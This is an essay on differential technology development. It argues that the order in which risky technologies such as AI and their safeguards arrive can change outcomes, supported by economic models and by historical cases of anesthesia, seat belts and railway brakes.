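# How the order in which AI and its safeguards arrive affects whether AI turns out well

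## What it means for technologies to arrive in a good or bad order

Some technologies reduce the harm that others do, so it can matter which comes first. European ships began crossing the Atlantic in the 1490s, three centuries before Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine, and the smallpox and other diseases they carried killed much of the population of the Americas. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why the two technologies had to arrive in that order. If vaccines had come first, the voyages might not have caused those epidemics.

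Companies are building increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while other researchers, often at the same companies, build tools for checking and securing them. The two kinds of work progress at different speeds. If the outcome depends on which arrives first, it is worth trying to change the order. This is usually called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

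### Safeguards and how they spread

A protective technology, or safeguard, reduces the harm another technology does. Sandberg distinguishes three kinds. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, such as carbon capture at a coal plant or the code locks added to American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology leaves the risky technology unchanged and protects people from it, as a vaccine protects against an engineered virus. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less danger, and solar power is the standard example. Some technologies could fit more than one kind. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but one could just as well say they modify it.

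The kinds differ more sharply in their economics. Two things are complements when each is worth more with the other present. Trains and brakes are complements because good brakes let a railway run faster trains, and brakes are worth nothing without trains. Most safety technologies complement the technology they make safe. This makes it hard to get them early, since few people will pay for brakes before there are trains. Substitutes reduce each other's value. Every cheap solar panel makes a coal plant worth a little less, so the plant's owner has a reason to resist solar power.

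A safeguard can also arrive with the danger. A rollout is bundled if the technology spreads together with its safeguard, as when new cars come with seat belts, and unbundled if it spreads without one. Email's rollout was unbundled, and for many years mail servers accepted messages without verifying who sent them.

### Three meanings of "arrive"

A technology's arrival can mean that someone has invented it, that those who want it can get it, or that it is in wide use. Which of two technologies arrives first can depend on which of these meanings we use.

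Smallpox complicates the example of the sea voyages. Sandberg mentions in a note that inoculation against smallpox, a cruder forerunner of vaccination, is recorded in China from 1549 and may be several centuries older. If the older date is right, a protection existed before Columbus sailed, but it did nothing for the Americas because neither the sailors nor the people they met had it. To change the outcome, the protection would have had to be in wide use in the right places, as well as invented earlier.

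The nuclear locks were similarly invented early but adopted late. They were ready in the 1960s and the US government required them, but the armed forces resented them and took many years to use them properly. Sandberg cites a report that the codes may have been all zeros.

For most purposes, a technology arrives when it is widely used, so the exposure window is the time between wide use of a risky technology and wide use of its safeguard. Weapons need a stricter test because a few users can do the damage. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied such a test to molecular nanotechnology, arguing that defenses should be deployed before offensive capabilities even become available to many independent powers.

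With AI, the longest delay may come between a technology becoming available and being widely used. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. In 2025 IFP judged that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be prohibitively expensive, but thought that better AI could make it affordable quite suddenly. The bottleneck would then be government procurement, which is slow for reasons unrelated to AI, and work to speed it up could start now.

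### Order, delay and gradualness

The effect of "slowing down" depends on whether it applies to all research, to a risky technology or to its safeguard. Suppose the technology will come into wide use in ten years and its safeguard in twelve, leaving an exposure window of two years. If all research ran at half speed, they would arrive in twenty and twenty-four years, in the same order but with a four-year window. At double speed, the window would shrink to one year. Delaying only the risky technology by three years, or bringing only the safeguard forward by three, would close the window because the safeguard would arrive first.

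So a case for changing the order is not necessarily a case for delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) goes further and argues that speeding up every sector equally usually lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to give up more for safety. The paper allows for exceptions, such as sufficiently extreme policy failures.

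The calculation is incomplete because much of the response to a danger is not research and does not speed up or slow down with everything else. Legislatures and courts do not work twice as fast because laboratories do. A general delay is less targeted than a plan to develop one particular safeguard first, but it gives legislatures and courts more time to act and allows time for safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the plan fails if it picks the wrong safeguard.

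A technology can also arrive in many small steps or in one leap, and small steps let people learn from early, weaker versions. Engineers could see how cars killed people and design against it because cars spread slowly. Sandberg makes the same point about language models, whose use in scams was foreseeable from what earlier, cruder text generators could do. Gradual progress makes a good order more likely because people building safeguards can practice on versions similar to the ones they will eventually face. It doesn't guarantee a good order, since a technology that improves gradually can still become dangerous before the safeguard is ready.

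Proposals to pause the training of larger AI models while safety research continues aim to change the order in which AI capabilities and safeguards arrive. A milder approach, called pacing, is to slow gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

### Where the idea comes from

Sandberg finds a possible first attempt in China's Warring States period. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and, in case that failed, spread knowledge of how to defend a city. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical.

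The modern term, "differential technological development", comes from Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological warfare agents. He also wanted to accelerate superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because he thought it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-replicating nanomachines and the arrival of defenses against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would classify superintelligence as a technology to accelerate, and takes this as one sign of how hard it is to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones.

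Bostrom focused on the order in which technologies arrive because he doubted that bans would hold. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories and the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work well enough even if some people break it, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could wipe out humanity.

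Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated the idea behind this in general form as the technological completion conjecture (Sandberg writes "technology completion conjecture"), which is that as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices, so it does not depend on whether computers use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors for switching. Funding can still bring one capability forward and delay another, but under the conjecture the neglected one eventually arrives, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

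The claim that every technological capability will eventually be developed could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or might be within reach and still never get built. If the claim is true, Bostrom says that how things go may still depend on the order in which technologies are developed. He also names the legal and cultural setting, individual choices and luck, and he points out that having a capability does not mean using it.

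Sandberg goes through a long list of attempted bans and finds that none worked completely, though some did well. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and reproductive cloning of humans never became common. Few people much wanted either technology. Bans also did better where the equipment was large, costly and visible, or where a single authority made the decision. They did badly against things that were light, cheap and in demand, such as the encryption software whose export the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have features of both kinds of technology. Training one takes an enormous and conspicuous data center, but demand is immense, and the finished model is a file that people can copy.

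Sandberg also makes a statistical argument, drawn from his earlier work with coauthors on what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that fifty laboratories could each build something that would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a one-in-twenty chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same calculation favors safeguards. If fifty funders each have a one-in-twenty chance of backing a useful safeguard, it will probably be funded, because only one of them has to back it.

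Nielsen thinks Bostrom's 2002 text is too dismissive of bans, since a front-door lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. That seems right, but it weakens the argument less than it may appear to. A ban that fails after thirty years still gives people thirty years to develop the safeguard, so an imperfect ban is itself a way to change the order. The case for caring about order also requires only a fair chance that the dangerous technology will arrive, not the full conjecture.

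For two decades the idea was known mostly to people who study extreme risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, believed that their 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, was the first academic article to set out the principle in full. The preprint also changed the definition in a useful way. Bostrom had sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial, while the preprint described exploiting "risk-reducing interactions between technologies" by changing their relative timing. Under this definition, a technology is protective in relation to another technology, so assessing any candidate means asking what it protects against.

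The model case was low-emission energy, which shows that a safeguard can be worth having even when it arrives very late. Coal had powered industry for generations before solar panels could compete, yet the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. According to the preprint, the approach can therefore help even when a harmful technology has already spread far. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), dropped the old name but kept the three kinds of safeguard. The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to shift its timing, and the article concludes only that both are "sometimes viable".

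Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version of this idea. *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralization, or differential. Buterin worries about dangerous technologies, but also about countering them with a central authority that has the power to watch people and forbid things. Buterin favors defenses that need no one in charge, whereas Bostrom in 2002 had listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reported that the essay inspired the incubator Entrepreneur First to start a program for new companies.

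In 2025 two organizations applied the argument to AI. IFP argued that AI progress is especially sensitive to its starting conditions, because capabilities grow fastest where data is plentiful and testing is fast. A well-chosen dataset could therefore determine whether the offensive or the defensive use of a capability comes first. IFP also argued that the original idea considers only the risks of new technologies and leaves out what people lose by waiting for the benefits. It cited an estimate that a list of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would together save about 3.6 million lives a year.

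According to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), nobody is likely to bring an important AI application forward by decades, and for the most profitable ones the possible gain may be a few weeks. But when AI is advancing fast, a few months can separate quite different levels of capability, so a small speed-up might be enough to reverse the order in which two technologies arrive. Forethought infers this from the pace of progress, not from a case in which someone actually reversed an order. It recommends preparing the data, interfaces and willing users in advance, so that a protective tool goes into use as soon as the underlying AI can support it.

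### The safeguards for AI

Several of these safeguards are themselves AI applications, and they are at very different stages. Checking tools test the work of AI systems so that people can rely on code or research they could not review unaided. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Secure compute means chips and data centers that make it hard to steal a model, alter it or run it unseen. Treaty verification would let governments that agree to limit AI confirm that the others are complying. Identity systems would let a bank or a website tell a person from an AI agent (a system that browses, makes payments or writes code with little supervision) and find out whom the agent is acting for. AI cyber defense is meant to find and repair software flaws before attackers with similar tools can use them. New encryption has to replace the current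 kind before anyone can break it. Sandberg regards the codes now being prepared against future quantum computers as a clear case of putting the safeguard first.

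## Why the order can change the outcome

Even if a risky technology and its safeguard will both be in wide use in twenty years, whichever comes first, the order can still matter. If the technology comes first, people may be harmed before the safeguard arrives, and the technology may lead to equipment, standards or laws that make the safeguard less effective.

### Harm during the exposure window

An invented example shows how the harm adds up. A new device has 1 million users in its first year, and the number doubles every year, reaching 16 million in the fifth. Each user buys one device and keeps it. The devices cause 10 injuries a year per million users without a safeguard, and 1 with it.

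| Injuries (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard from the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Safeguard after year 3, on every device | 10 | 20 | 40 | 8 | 16 | 94 |
| Safeguard after year 3, on new devices only | 10 | 20 | 40 | 44 | 52 | 166 |
| No safeguard | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 310 |

The late safeguard is still well worth having. If it reaches every device after year 3, it prevents 216 of the 310 injuries. But 63 more injuries occur than with a safeguard from the start. The first year of delay adds 9 injuries, the second 18 and the third 36, because use keeps doubling. A fourth would add 72, more than the first three together.

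The example assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which suits consumer products better than weapons.

How much of the loss is permanent depends on the kind of harm. A bank can refund the victims of a fraud that a later safeguard would have stopped, but nobody can reverse a death. Some safeguards also cannot be added late. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) worries that AI will let people forge historical records, and suggests a digital library with time stamps that nobody can alter. A stamp proves that a file existed on the day it was stamped. The library has to be built before convincing forgeries are common, because after that, stamping an old photograph no longer shows that it is genuine.

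### Refitting what is already in use

In the table, the difference between 94 and 166 injuries comes entirely from the 4 million devices that people bought before the safeguard existed. In year 5 they are a quarter of all devices but cause 40 of the 52 injuries. Leaving them without the safeguard does as much harm as waiting another year for a safeguard that reaches every device, which would also bring the total to 166.

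Cars are close to the case in which only new units get the safeguard. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (Highway Loss Data Institute [HLDI], 2024) reports that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. HLDI (2015) had earlier predicted that front crash prevention, introduced in the United States in 2000, would not reach 95% of registered vehicles until 2045. It estimated that requiring such features on 2016 models would speed up the spread of some of them by at most six years, because the rule would not apply to older cars.

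Software can be much easier to refit. When an AI company runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model for every user at once. It can't do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it has no way to change the copies other people already have.

Even where the maker can reach every unit, a safeguard added late may work poorly. Sandberg quotes the security engineering saying that security should be "built in", and says that safety technologies often become ineffective if engineers add them late in a project. By then, other parts of the design depend on the parts that would have to change. He thinks this is even more true of organizations, where adding a safeguard late means changing how people work.

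### What the first arrival locks in

An installed base eventually wears out. Lock-in can last longer because people keep choosing the old technology even when they are free to choose something safer. Sandberg lists several reasons. The first technology attracts investment and sets the standard that later ones must match. It shapes what the public expects, and regulators write their rules around it. It may also have network effects, meaning each user makes it more valuable to the others. For instance, someone who moves alone to a safer messaging app has nobody to write to, so the safer app may fail even if everyone would prefer to switch together.

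Gans applies a similar argument to AI research. Market pressure and the race to beat benchmarks push developers toward a few architectures, and by the time a harm surfaces, the dominant architecture may be so far ahead that switching is difficult or impossible. He points to nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor designs at the expense of safety and efficiency. He proposes funding several architectures even while one dominates, so that regulators have an alternative.

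It is hard to know early enough what to fund. In Sandberg's version of the Collingridge dilemma, people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Lock-in is therefore a reason to act when people know least about which harms to expect.

Path dependence can also favor a safeguard, if the safeguard becomes the standard. It need not be permanent, either. Sandberg reads the technological completion conjecture as denying that path dependence lasts in the very long run. Even so, it could harm people for several decades.

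### Missing complements

The idea of complements, introduced earlier with trains and brakes, has an exact form. Let *f(a, b)* be how well things go, where *a* is 1 if the risky technology is in use and 0 if not, and *b* is the same for the safeguard. The two are complements if

*f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0)*

The left side is what the technology adds when the safeguard is already in place, and the right side is what it adds without it. Rearranging the terms gives *f(1,1) − f(1,0) ≥ f(0,1) − f(0,0)*, so the safeguard also adds more when the technology is there. Cassiman and Veugelers (2002), in *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, use this condition to study whether a firm's own research makes the technology it buys from others more valuable. For substitutes, such as solar power and coal, the inequality is reversed.

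Suppose, again with invented numbers, that having neither is worth 0 a year, the technology alone −5, the safeguard alone −1 (it costs money and protects against nothing) and both together 10. The technology adds 11 with the safeguard and subtracts 5 without it, so the condition holds. The condition alone doesn't show that order matters, since either order ends at 10 a year, but order determines the value of the years in between. If the two arrive three years apart, those years total −15 with the technology first and −3 with the safeguard first.

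With these numbers, a society that starts with neither the technology nor the safeguard becomes worse off if it adds only one. If it tries one change at a time and drops whatever disappoints, it never gets to 10. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, use this reasoning to explain why foreign companies that copied single Japanese business practices were often disappointed, while some that adopted many at once did well. They add that reformers usually have to work piece by piece, so results may get worse at first and the reformers may give up before the remaining pieces are in place. Similarly, people might reject a technology that arrives without its safeguard, even though they would have welcomed the two together.

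The theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, is a more general warning about partial fixes. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three equally important goods. One is untaxed and another has a 10% tax that cannot be changed. If the third good has a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax lowers welfare, even though the tax would be a flaw in an otherwise perfect economy. Abolishing it shifts spending toward the third good and away from the one with the fixed tax, which people were already buying too little of. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the third good does harm.

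A safeguard can also make things worse if it arrives before the resources it depends on. If a town installs smoke alarms that call the fire brigade automatically but doesn't hire more firefighters, false alarms may keep the crews busy and leave the town less safe than before.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who know too little to find the best compromise should meet each condition they can. He reasoned that a mistaken step away from the textbook setting does more harm than an equally large correct step does good. Lipsey replied that this is an argument for keeping the current policy, whatever it is. He also rejected Ng's assumption that losses grow faster and faster with distance from the best setting, because it would mean that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. Without that assumption, he sees no general presumption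 in favor of any policy, including leaving things alone.

I take this as a reason to study how a safeguard works with the conditions around it, but only as a weak reason to doubt partial safeguards in general. The theorem shows that a partial fix can do harm, but not that it usually does, and some partial fixes still help, as a seat belt does in a car with worn brakes.

### When order matters little

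A late safeguard may be nearly as good as an early one if the harm can be reversed and the safeguard is easy to add afterward. For example, a company that discovers a billing error in its software can correct the program and repay its customers. Building the safeguard first might even be wasteful if better AI could soon make it much less work to build, as with formal verification. IFP recommends watching the most advanced AI models for new capabilities and using the "adaptation buffer", the period before a capability becomes widely available, to build defenses against it.

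Using a technology can also lead people to develop its safeguards. Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied what happened after the press reported in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. Patents and regulatory clearances show that manufacturers responded by developing more technology to reduce the risk. Conditions favored this response, since the injuries could be traced to a particular kind of machine and buyers could buy from other manufacturers. But fear of liability can discourage innovation. Gans cites other work by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed the law might extend product liability.

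A stronger objection to putting the safeguard first is that people may be unable to design it until they have seen the technology in use. Gans models this possibility over two periods, with a regulator who is more likely to discover any harm when more AI is adopted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 3 per period, and that both periods count equally. Full adoption has an expected first-period value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but it reveals whether the AI is harmful. Society then abandons the AI if it is harmful and otherwise, with a 60% chance, gains 1 in the second period. The total expected value is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 0 if society doesn't adopt AI and so never learns whether it is harmful.

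If society cannot abandon the AI, the second period is also worth −0.2 on average, and full adoption loses 0.4 in total. Even a partial trial loses on average, though it would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were 34%. Gans finds more generally that when adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimist more cautious and can lead a mild pessimist to start small.

The case for delay relies on a different assumption about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. Gans attributes this conclusion to their assumption that people learn about the risks over time, however little anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when people change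 their behavior in response to a technology. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects once everyone uses it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning. Some discoveries in the model need scale and time together, as when a side effect becomes visible only after years, so society can't learn everything sooner just by adopting faster. Because the technology's scale can never go down in their model, they recommend a speed limit, a cap on scale that regulators adjust as they learn more. Of the policies they consider, this one gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. A company in the model cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, society has reason to welcome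 that choice.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the possibility that people find a way to make a harmful technology safe, and assume that this is no easier, and may be harder, at large scale. Slower growth then gives people time to build the safeguard as well as time to learn. Their model supports caution only to the extent that scaling is irreversible. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training larger AI models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and scaling had taught people a great deal. That is fair evidence about the models released in those three years, but much weaker evidence about an irreversible harm that would appear only in a more capable model.

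### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

The most useful comparison would be between places that adopted both the technology and the safeguard, but in different orders. If the places with a late safeguard suffer more harm at first and then catch up, the extra harm came only from the time they spent without it. If they are still worse off ten years after both are in wide use, and their old equipment is gone, the delay has probably led to other changes that are hard to reverse. Careful governments may adopt safeguards early and also do many other things well, so the comparison is more convincing where the timing was accidental.

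To test whether a technology and its safeguard are complements, researchers ideally need results for all four combinations in the formula. They usually lack results for the safeguard alone, because hardly anyone has it without the technology. Cassiman and Veugelers had data on all four combinations for a different pair of activities, doing research and buying technology, among Belgian manufacturers. Firms that did both earned a larger share of their sales from new products than firms that did only one. The two activities also tended to occur together, but that may be because well-run firms do both, even if neither helps the other.

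A better test is to find something that directly affects only one of the two and check whether the other changes as well. Cassiman and Veugelers used a firm's ability to protect its inventions, for example through secrecy. This directly encouraged only in-house research, yet firms that had it also bought more technology. A subsidy for a safeguard could allow a similar test of whether use of the risky technology rises when the safeguard gets cheaper. However, Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several common methods for estimating such effects give biased answers under plausible assumptions about what researchers cannot observe.

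Refitting is easier to measure, by counting how many old units have the safeguard a few years after its release. We could test whether people can design safeguards before a technology is in use by comparing the serious problems that testers found before release with those that appeared only afterwards. If testers found most of them, there was no need to wait for real-world use. When people do develop a safeguard in response to use, the length of the delay also matters. Three years may be acceptable for a hospital scanner, but a technology whose users double every year would have eight times as many by then.

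## Historical cases: safeguards that came late and safeguards that came first

Nobody has compared similar countries that adopted the same technology and safeguard in opposite orders, so arguments about order usually rest on single historical cases. Surgical anesthesia and the motor car each spread for decades without an important safeguard. American railways had to adopt a safeguard by law to keep operating, and scientists agreed to make one a condition of continuing early genetic engineering. The records of all four cases are good enough to check parts of the usual accounts, and the evidence for some parts is weaker than those accounts suggest.

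### Anesthesia before antisepsis

On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut a tumor from his jaw. As Gawande recounts in *Slow Ideas* (2013), surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and by the following June it had reached most regions of the world. Ether removed the pain of surgery but did not prevent the infections that followed, which killed up to half of the patients who had major operations. Surgeons had been using ether for about 20 years by 1867, when Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, began publishing his antiseptic method, which used carbolic acid to kill germs in the wound.

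People who cite this as a bad order usually claim that painless surgery led to many more operations and that operations became more deadly.

There is good evidence that surgeons operated more often after ether was introduced. The historian Stephanie Snow, in *Operations Without Pain* (2006), cites a report in the *Lancet* that the number of operations in London had "more than doubled" by April 1847. William Fergusson of King's College Hospital operated on about one in eight of his surgical patients before ether and one in three afterwards. Massachusetts General saw a similar increase. Andrew, Gitlin and Desai (2022), in *Surgical operations at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846 and 1847*, found that the share of women among surgical patients also doubled, and that several records mention infected wounds.

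The change came from patients, who had often refused operations because of the pain and now agreed to them. Snow finds no evidence that surgeons had become more willing to operate. At St George's Hospital, over 90% of the arm and leg amputations under ether in the first five months of 1847 were for chronic disease of the wrist or ankle. Other patients accepted a small operation early, such as the removal of an infected toenail, when they might previously have waited until only an amputation could save them, so some of the extra operations probably prevented deaths.

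The second claim is much harder to establish. The Edinburgh professor James Young Simpson, who had introduced chloroform as an alternative to ether, asked hospitals for their results and published them in 1848. The figures in his *Anaesthesia in Surgery* cover amputations of the thigh, leg and arm.

| Deaths after amputation | Without ether | With ether |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary, or for injury | 88 of 230 (38%) | 25 of 73 (34%) |
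| Secondary, or for disease | 95 of 388 (24%) | 46 of 229 (20%) |
| All | 183 of 618 (29.6%) | 71 of 302 (23.5%) |

Ether patients did better in both groups, but the totals exaggerate the difference because fewer of them had amputations after an injury, which were the more dangerous kind. If the ether patients had had the same mix of cases as the earlier patients, 25.4% of them would have died, and their advantage would have been about four percentage points instead of six.

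Eight years later the surgeon James Arnott reached the opposite conclusion in *On the effect of chloroform upon the result of surgical operations*. He attacked Simpson's statistics and presented tables in which deaths from amputation in London hospitals had increased since chloroform came into use. Neither man was neutral, since Simpson was defending anesthesia by inhalation and Arnott was promoting his own method, numbing the skin by freezing it.

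Figures from St George's Hospital suggest that little had changed. Packard, in *Surgery*, an 1861 digest of medical news, gives 41 deaths in 149 amputations there over seven years. Excluding forearm amputations, as Simpson did, the figure is 41 of 138, or 29.7%, almost exactly the rate Simpson found in British hospitals before ether. This is one hospital with its own mix of patients, so the match could be partly luck. A rise in the death rate elsewhere wouldn't necessarily be due to anesthesia. *Statistics of Amputations in the New York Hospital*, which covers 1839 to 1848, attributes worsening results in both New York and London to the terrible injuries from railway accidents.

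By the 1860s many surgeons believed that infection was getting worse in large city hospitals, a problem Simpson called "hospitalism". Brown (2022), in *The 'New World of Surgery'*, considers it debatable whether there was a real crisis. Some historians find it plausible that wounds did worse as cities grew and industrialized, while others think there would have been no controversy without Simpson.

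Most likely, the number of operations rose sharply while the risk of each operation stayed about the same. More people would then have died after surgery, but not necessarily more people overall, since some of them would have died of their disease without surgery. A better measure of the harm done by the order is the number of deaths antisepsis would have prevented if it had been available from the start.

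Lister's own figures make that number look large. Of 35 amputation patients in his wards before he introduced the method, 16 died, compared with 6 of the next 40. But the death rate after arm amputations in the whole Glasgow infirmary rose from 9% in 1865 to 60% in 1867. Lister left 1865 out of his comparison, saying the records were imperfect. The infirmary's rate then fell slowly, to around 15% by 1895, while people in Glasgow were also becoming better fed. Later results elsewhere were much better. An 1895 address to Oxfordshire doctors, *The Progress of Surgery in the Last Twenty-Five Years*, reports 14 deaths in 321 amputations with antiseptic treatment. Antisepsis clearly saved many lives, but we can't reliably estimate from these figures how many it would have saved between 1846 and 1867.

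Surgeons were also slow to adopt antisepsis. According to Brown, the dispute over it lasted until at least the mid-1880s. Gawande attributes the faster adoption of anesthesia to what each did for the surgeon. Pain was visible and immediate, and ether turned a struggle with a screaming patient into a calm procedure. Germs were invisible, their effects appeared days later, and the carbolic acid used to kill them burned the surgeon's hands.

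The reaction to chloroform fits this explanation. Chloroform occasionally killed patients on the operating table, including seven in London hospitals between March 1853 and December 1854. Snow shows that surgeons at the London Hospital used it in 60% of amputations in 1852 and only 9% in 1854. A few sudden deaths changed their practice within two years, while infection, which killed far more patients, continued much as before.

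Lister's antiseptic method was not available in 1846 because it relied on research on fermentation that Louis Pasteur had not yet done. But a cruder safeguard appeared within a year of Morton's demonstration. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who had no theory of germs, began making the staff of a maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. About 11% of the mothers there had died in 1846, and just over 1% died in 1848. Most doctors ignored or rejected the practice.

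The benefits of anesthesia were also delayed because it arrived before infection control. Greene's statistics in *Anesthesia and the development of surgery (1846–1896)* (1979) show that surgeons operated almost entirely on the limbs and the surface of the body before 1846, and that this was generally still true for the next 50 years. Opening the abdomen painlessly was of limited use while infection so often killed the patient afterwards. Anesthesia and infection control were complements, though Greene adds that surgery also had to wait for better pathology and physiology.

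### Cars before seat belts

Americans bought cars in large numbers in the 1920s. Pilots already wore seat belts, but American carmakers did not offer them until about 1950, and front belts became standard equipment only with the 1964 models. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and the first federal standard took effect in 1968.

Even then, most people didn't wear their belts. About 14% of drivers wore one in 1984, the year New York passed the first state law requiring it, and belt wearers didn't become a clear majority until the early 1990s. The exposure window therefore lasted around 70 years, and belts were on sale for the last 40.

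Official US statistics give the number of deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles traveled.

| Year | 1921 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1966 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 24.1 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Much of the improvement came before the 1966 law. Deaths per mile driven fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966 and by 80% between 1966 and 2019, which is about 3% a year in both periods. Roads, traffic signals, tires, brakes, hospitals and drivers all got better without a federal standard. Annual deaths still rose nearly fourfold between 1921 and 1966, from about 13,000 to 51,000, because Americans were driving 17 times as far.

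The trend therefore can't show what the standards achieved. It could have continued without them, or it could have stalled, as it did in the early 1960s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, avoids this problem by comparing real crashes of vehicles with and without a particular feature. It then adds up the lives each feature saved.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that these standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. An earlier estimate, described in The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), found 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them, more than all the other safety features combined.

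About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019. If vehicle safety technology saved another 40,000, the death rate without it would have been about 2.3 per 100 million miles instead of 1.1, which is still less than half the rate in 1966. By NHTSA's numbers, everything other than vehicle safety technology did at least as much as that technology to make driving safer between 1966 and 2019. This agrees fairly well with another NHTSA estimate, in *How vehicle safety has improved over decades*, that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower fatality risk for its occupants than the average vehicle of the late 1950s.

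The totals are best treated as approximate. A comparison of vehicles that have already crashed can't detect whether protected drivers take more risks and crash more often. Carmakers would also have added some features without being required to. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, an NHTSA report, attribute 63% of the net benefits to the federal requirements and the rest to equipment that companies supplied voluntarily, but this split depends on assumptions about what the companies would have done without the requirements. The benefits are so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a good deal. The report estimates benefits of $17.3 trillion over 52 years and costs of just over $1 trillion. Excluding lost quality of life, the benefits are still $3.7 trillion.

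A rough calculation shows how many lives earlier seat belts might have saved. Around 36,000 people a year died on American roads in the 1950s. Suppose that 25,000 of them were inside a vehicle and that a lap belt would have cut their risk of death by a third. If half of them had worn one, about 4,200 fewer would have died each year. If only 14% had, as in 1984, about 1,200 fewer would have died. Most of the potential benefit depended on people habitually wearing belts, which took longer to achieve than introducing them.

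Carmakers had the technology to install seat belts in the 1920s, but buyers did not demand them and carmakers saw little profit in them. Ford promoted belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, and when Chevrolet outsold it that year, many people in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Officials and companies mostly blamed crashes on bad drivers, so the design of the car seemed irrelevant.

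### Railway brakes and couplers

Until the 1890s, an iron link and a pin joined most American freight cars. As two cars rolled together, a brakeman stood between them, guided the link into its socket and dropped the pin through it. Men who mistimed this lost fingers, hands or their lives. To slow the train, brakemen climbed onto the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one, even in rain and ice.

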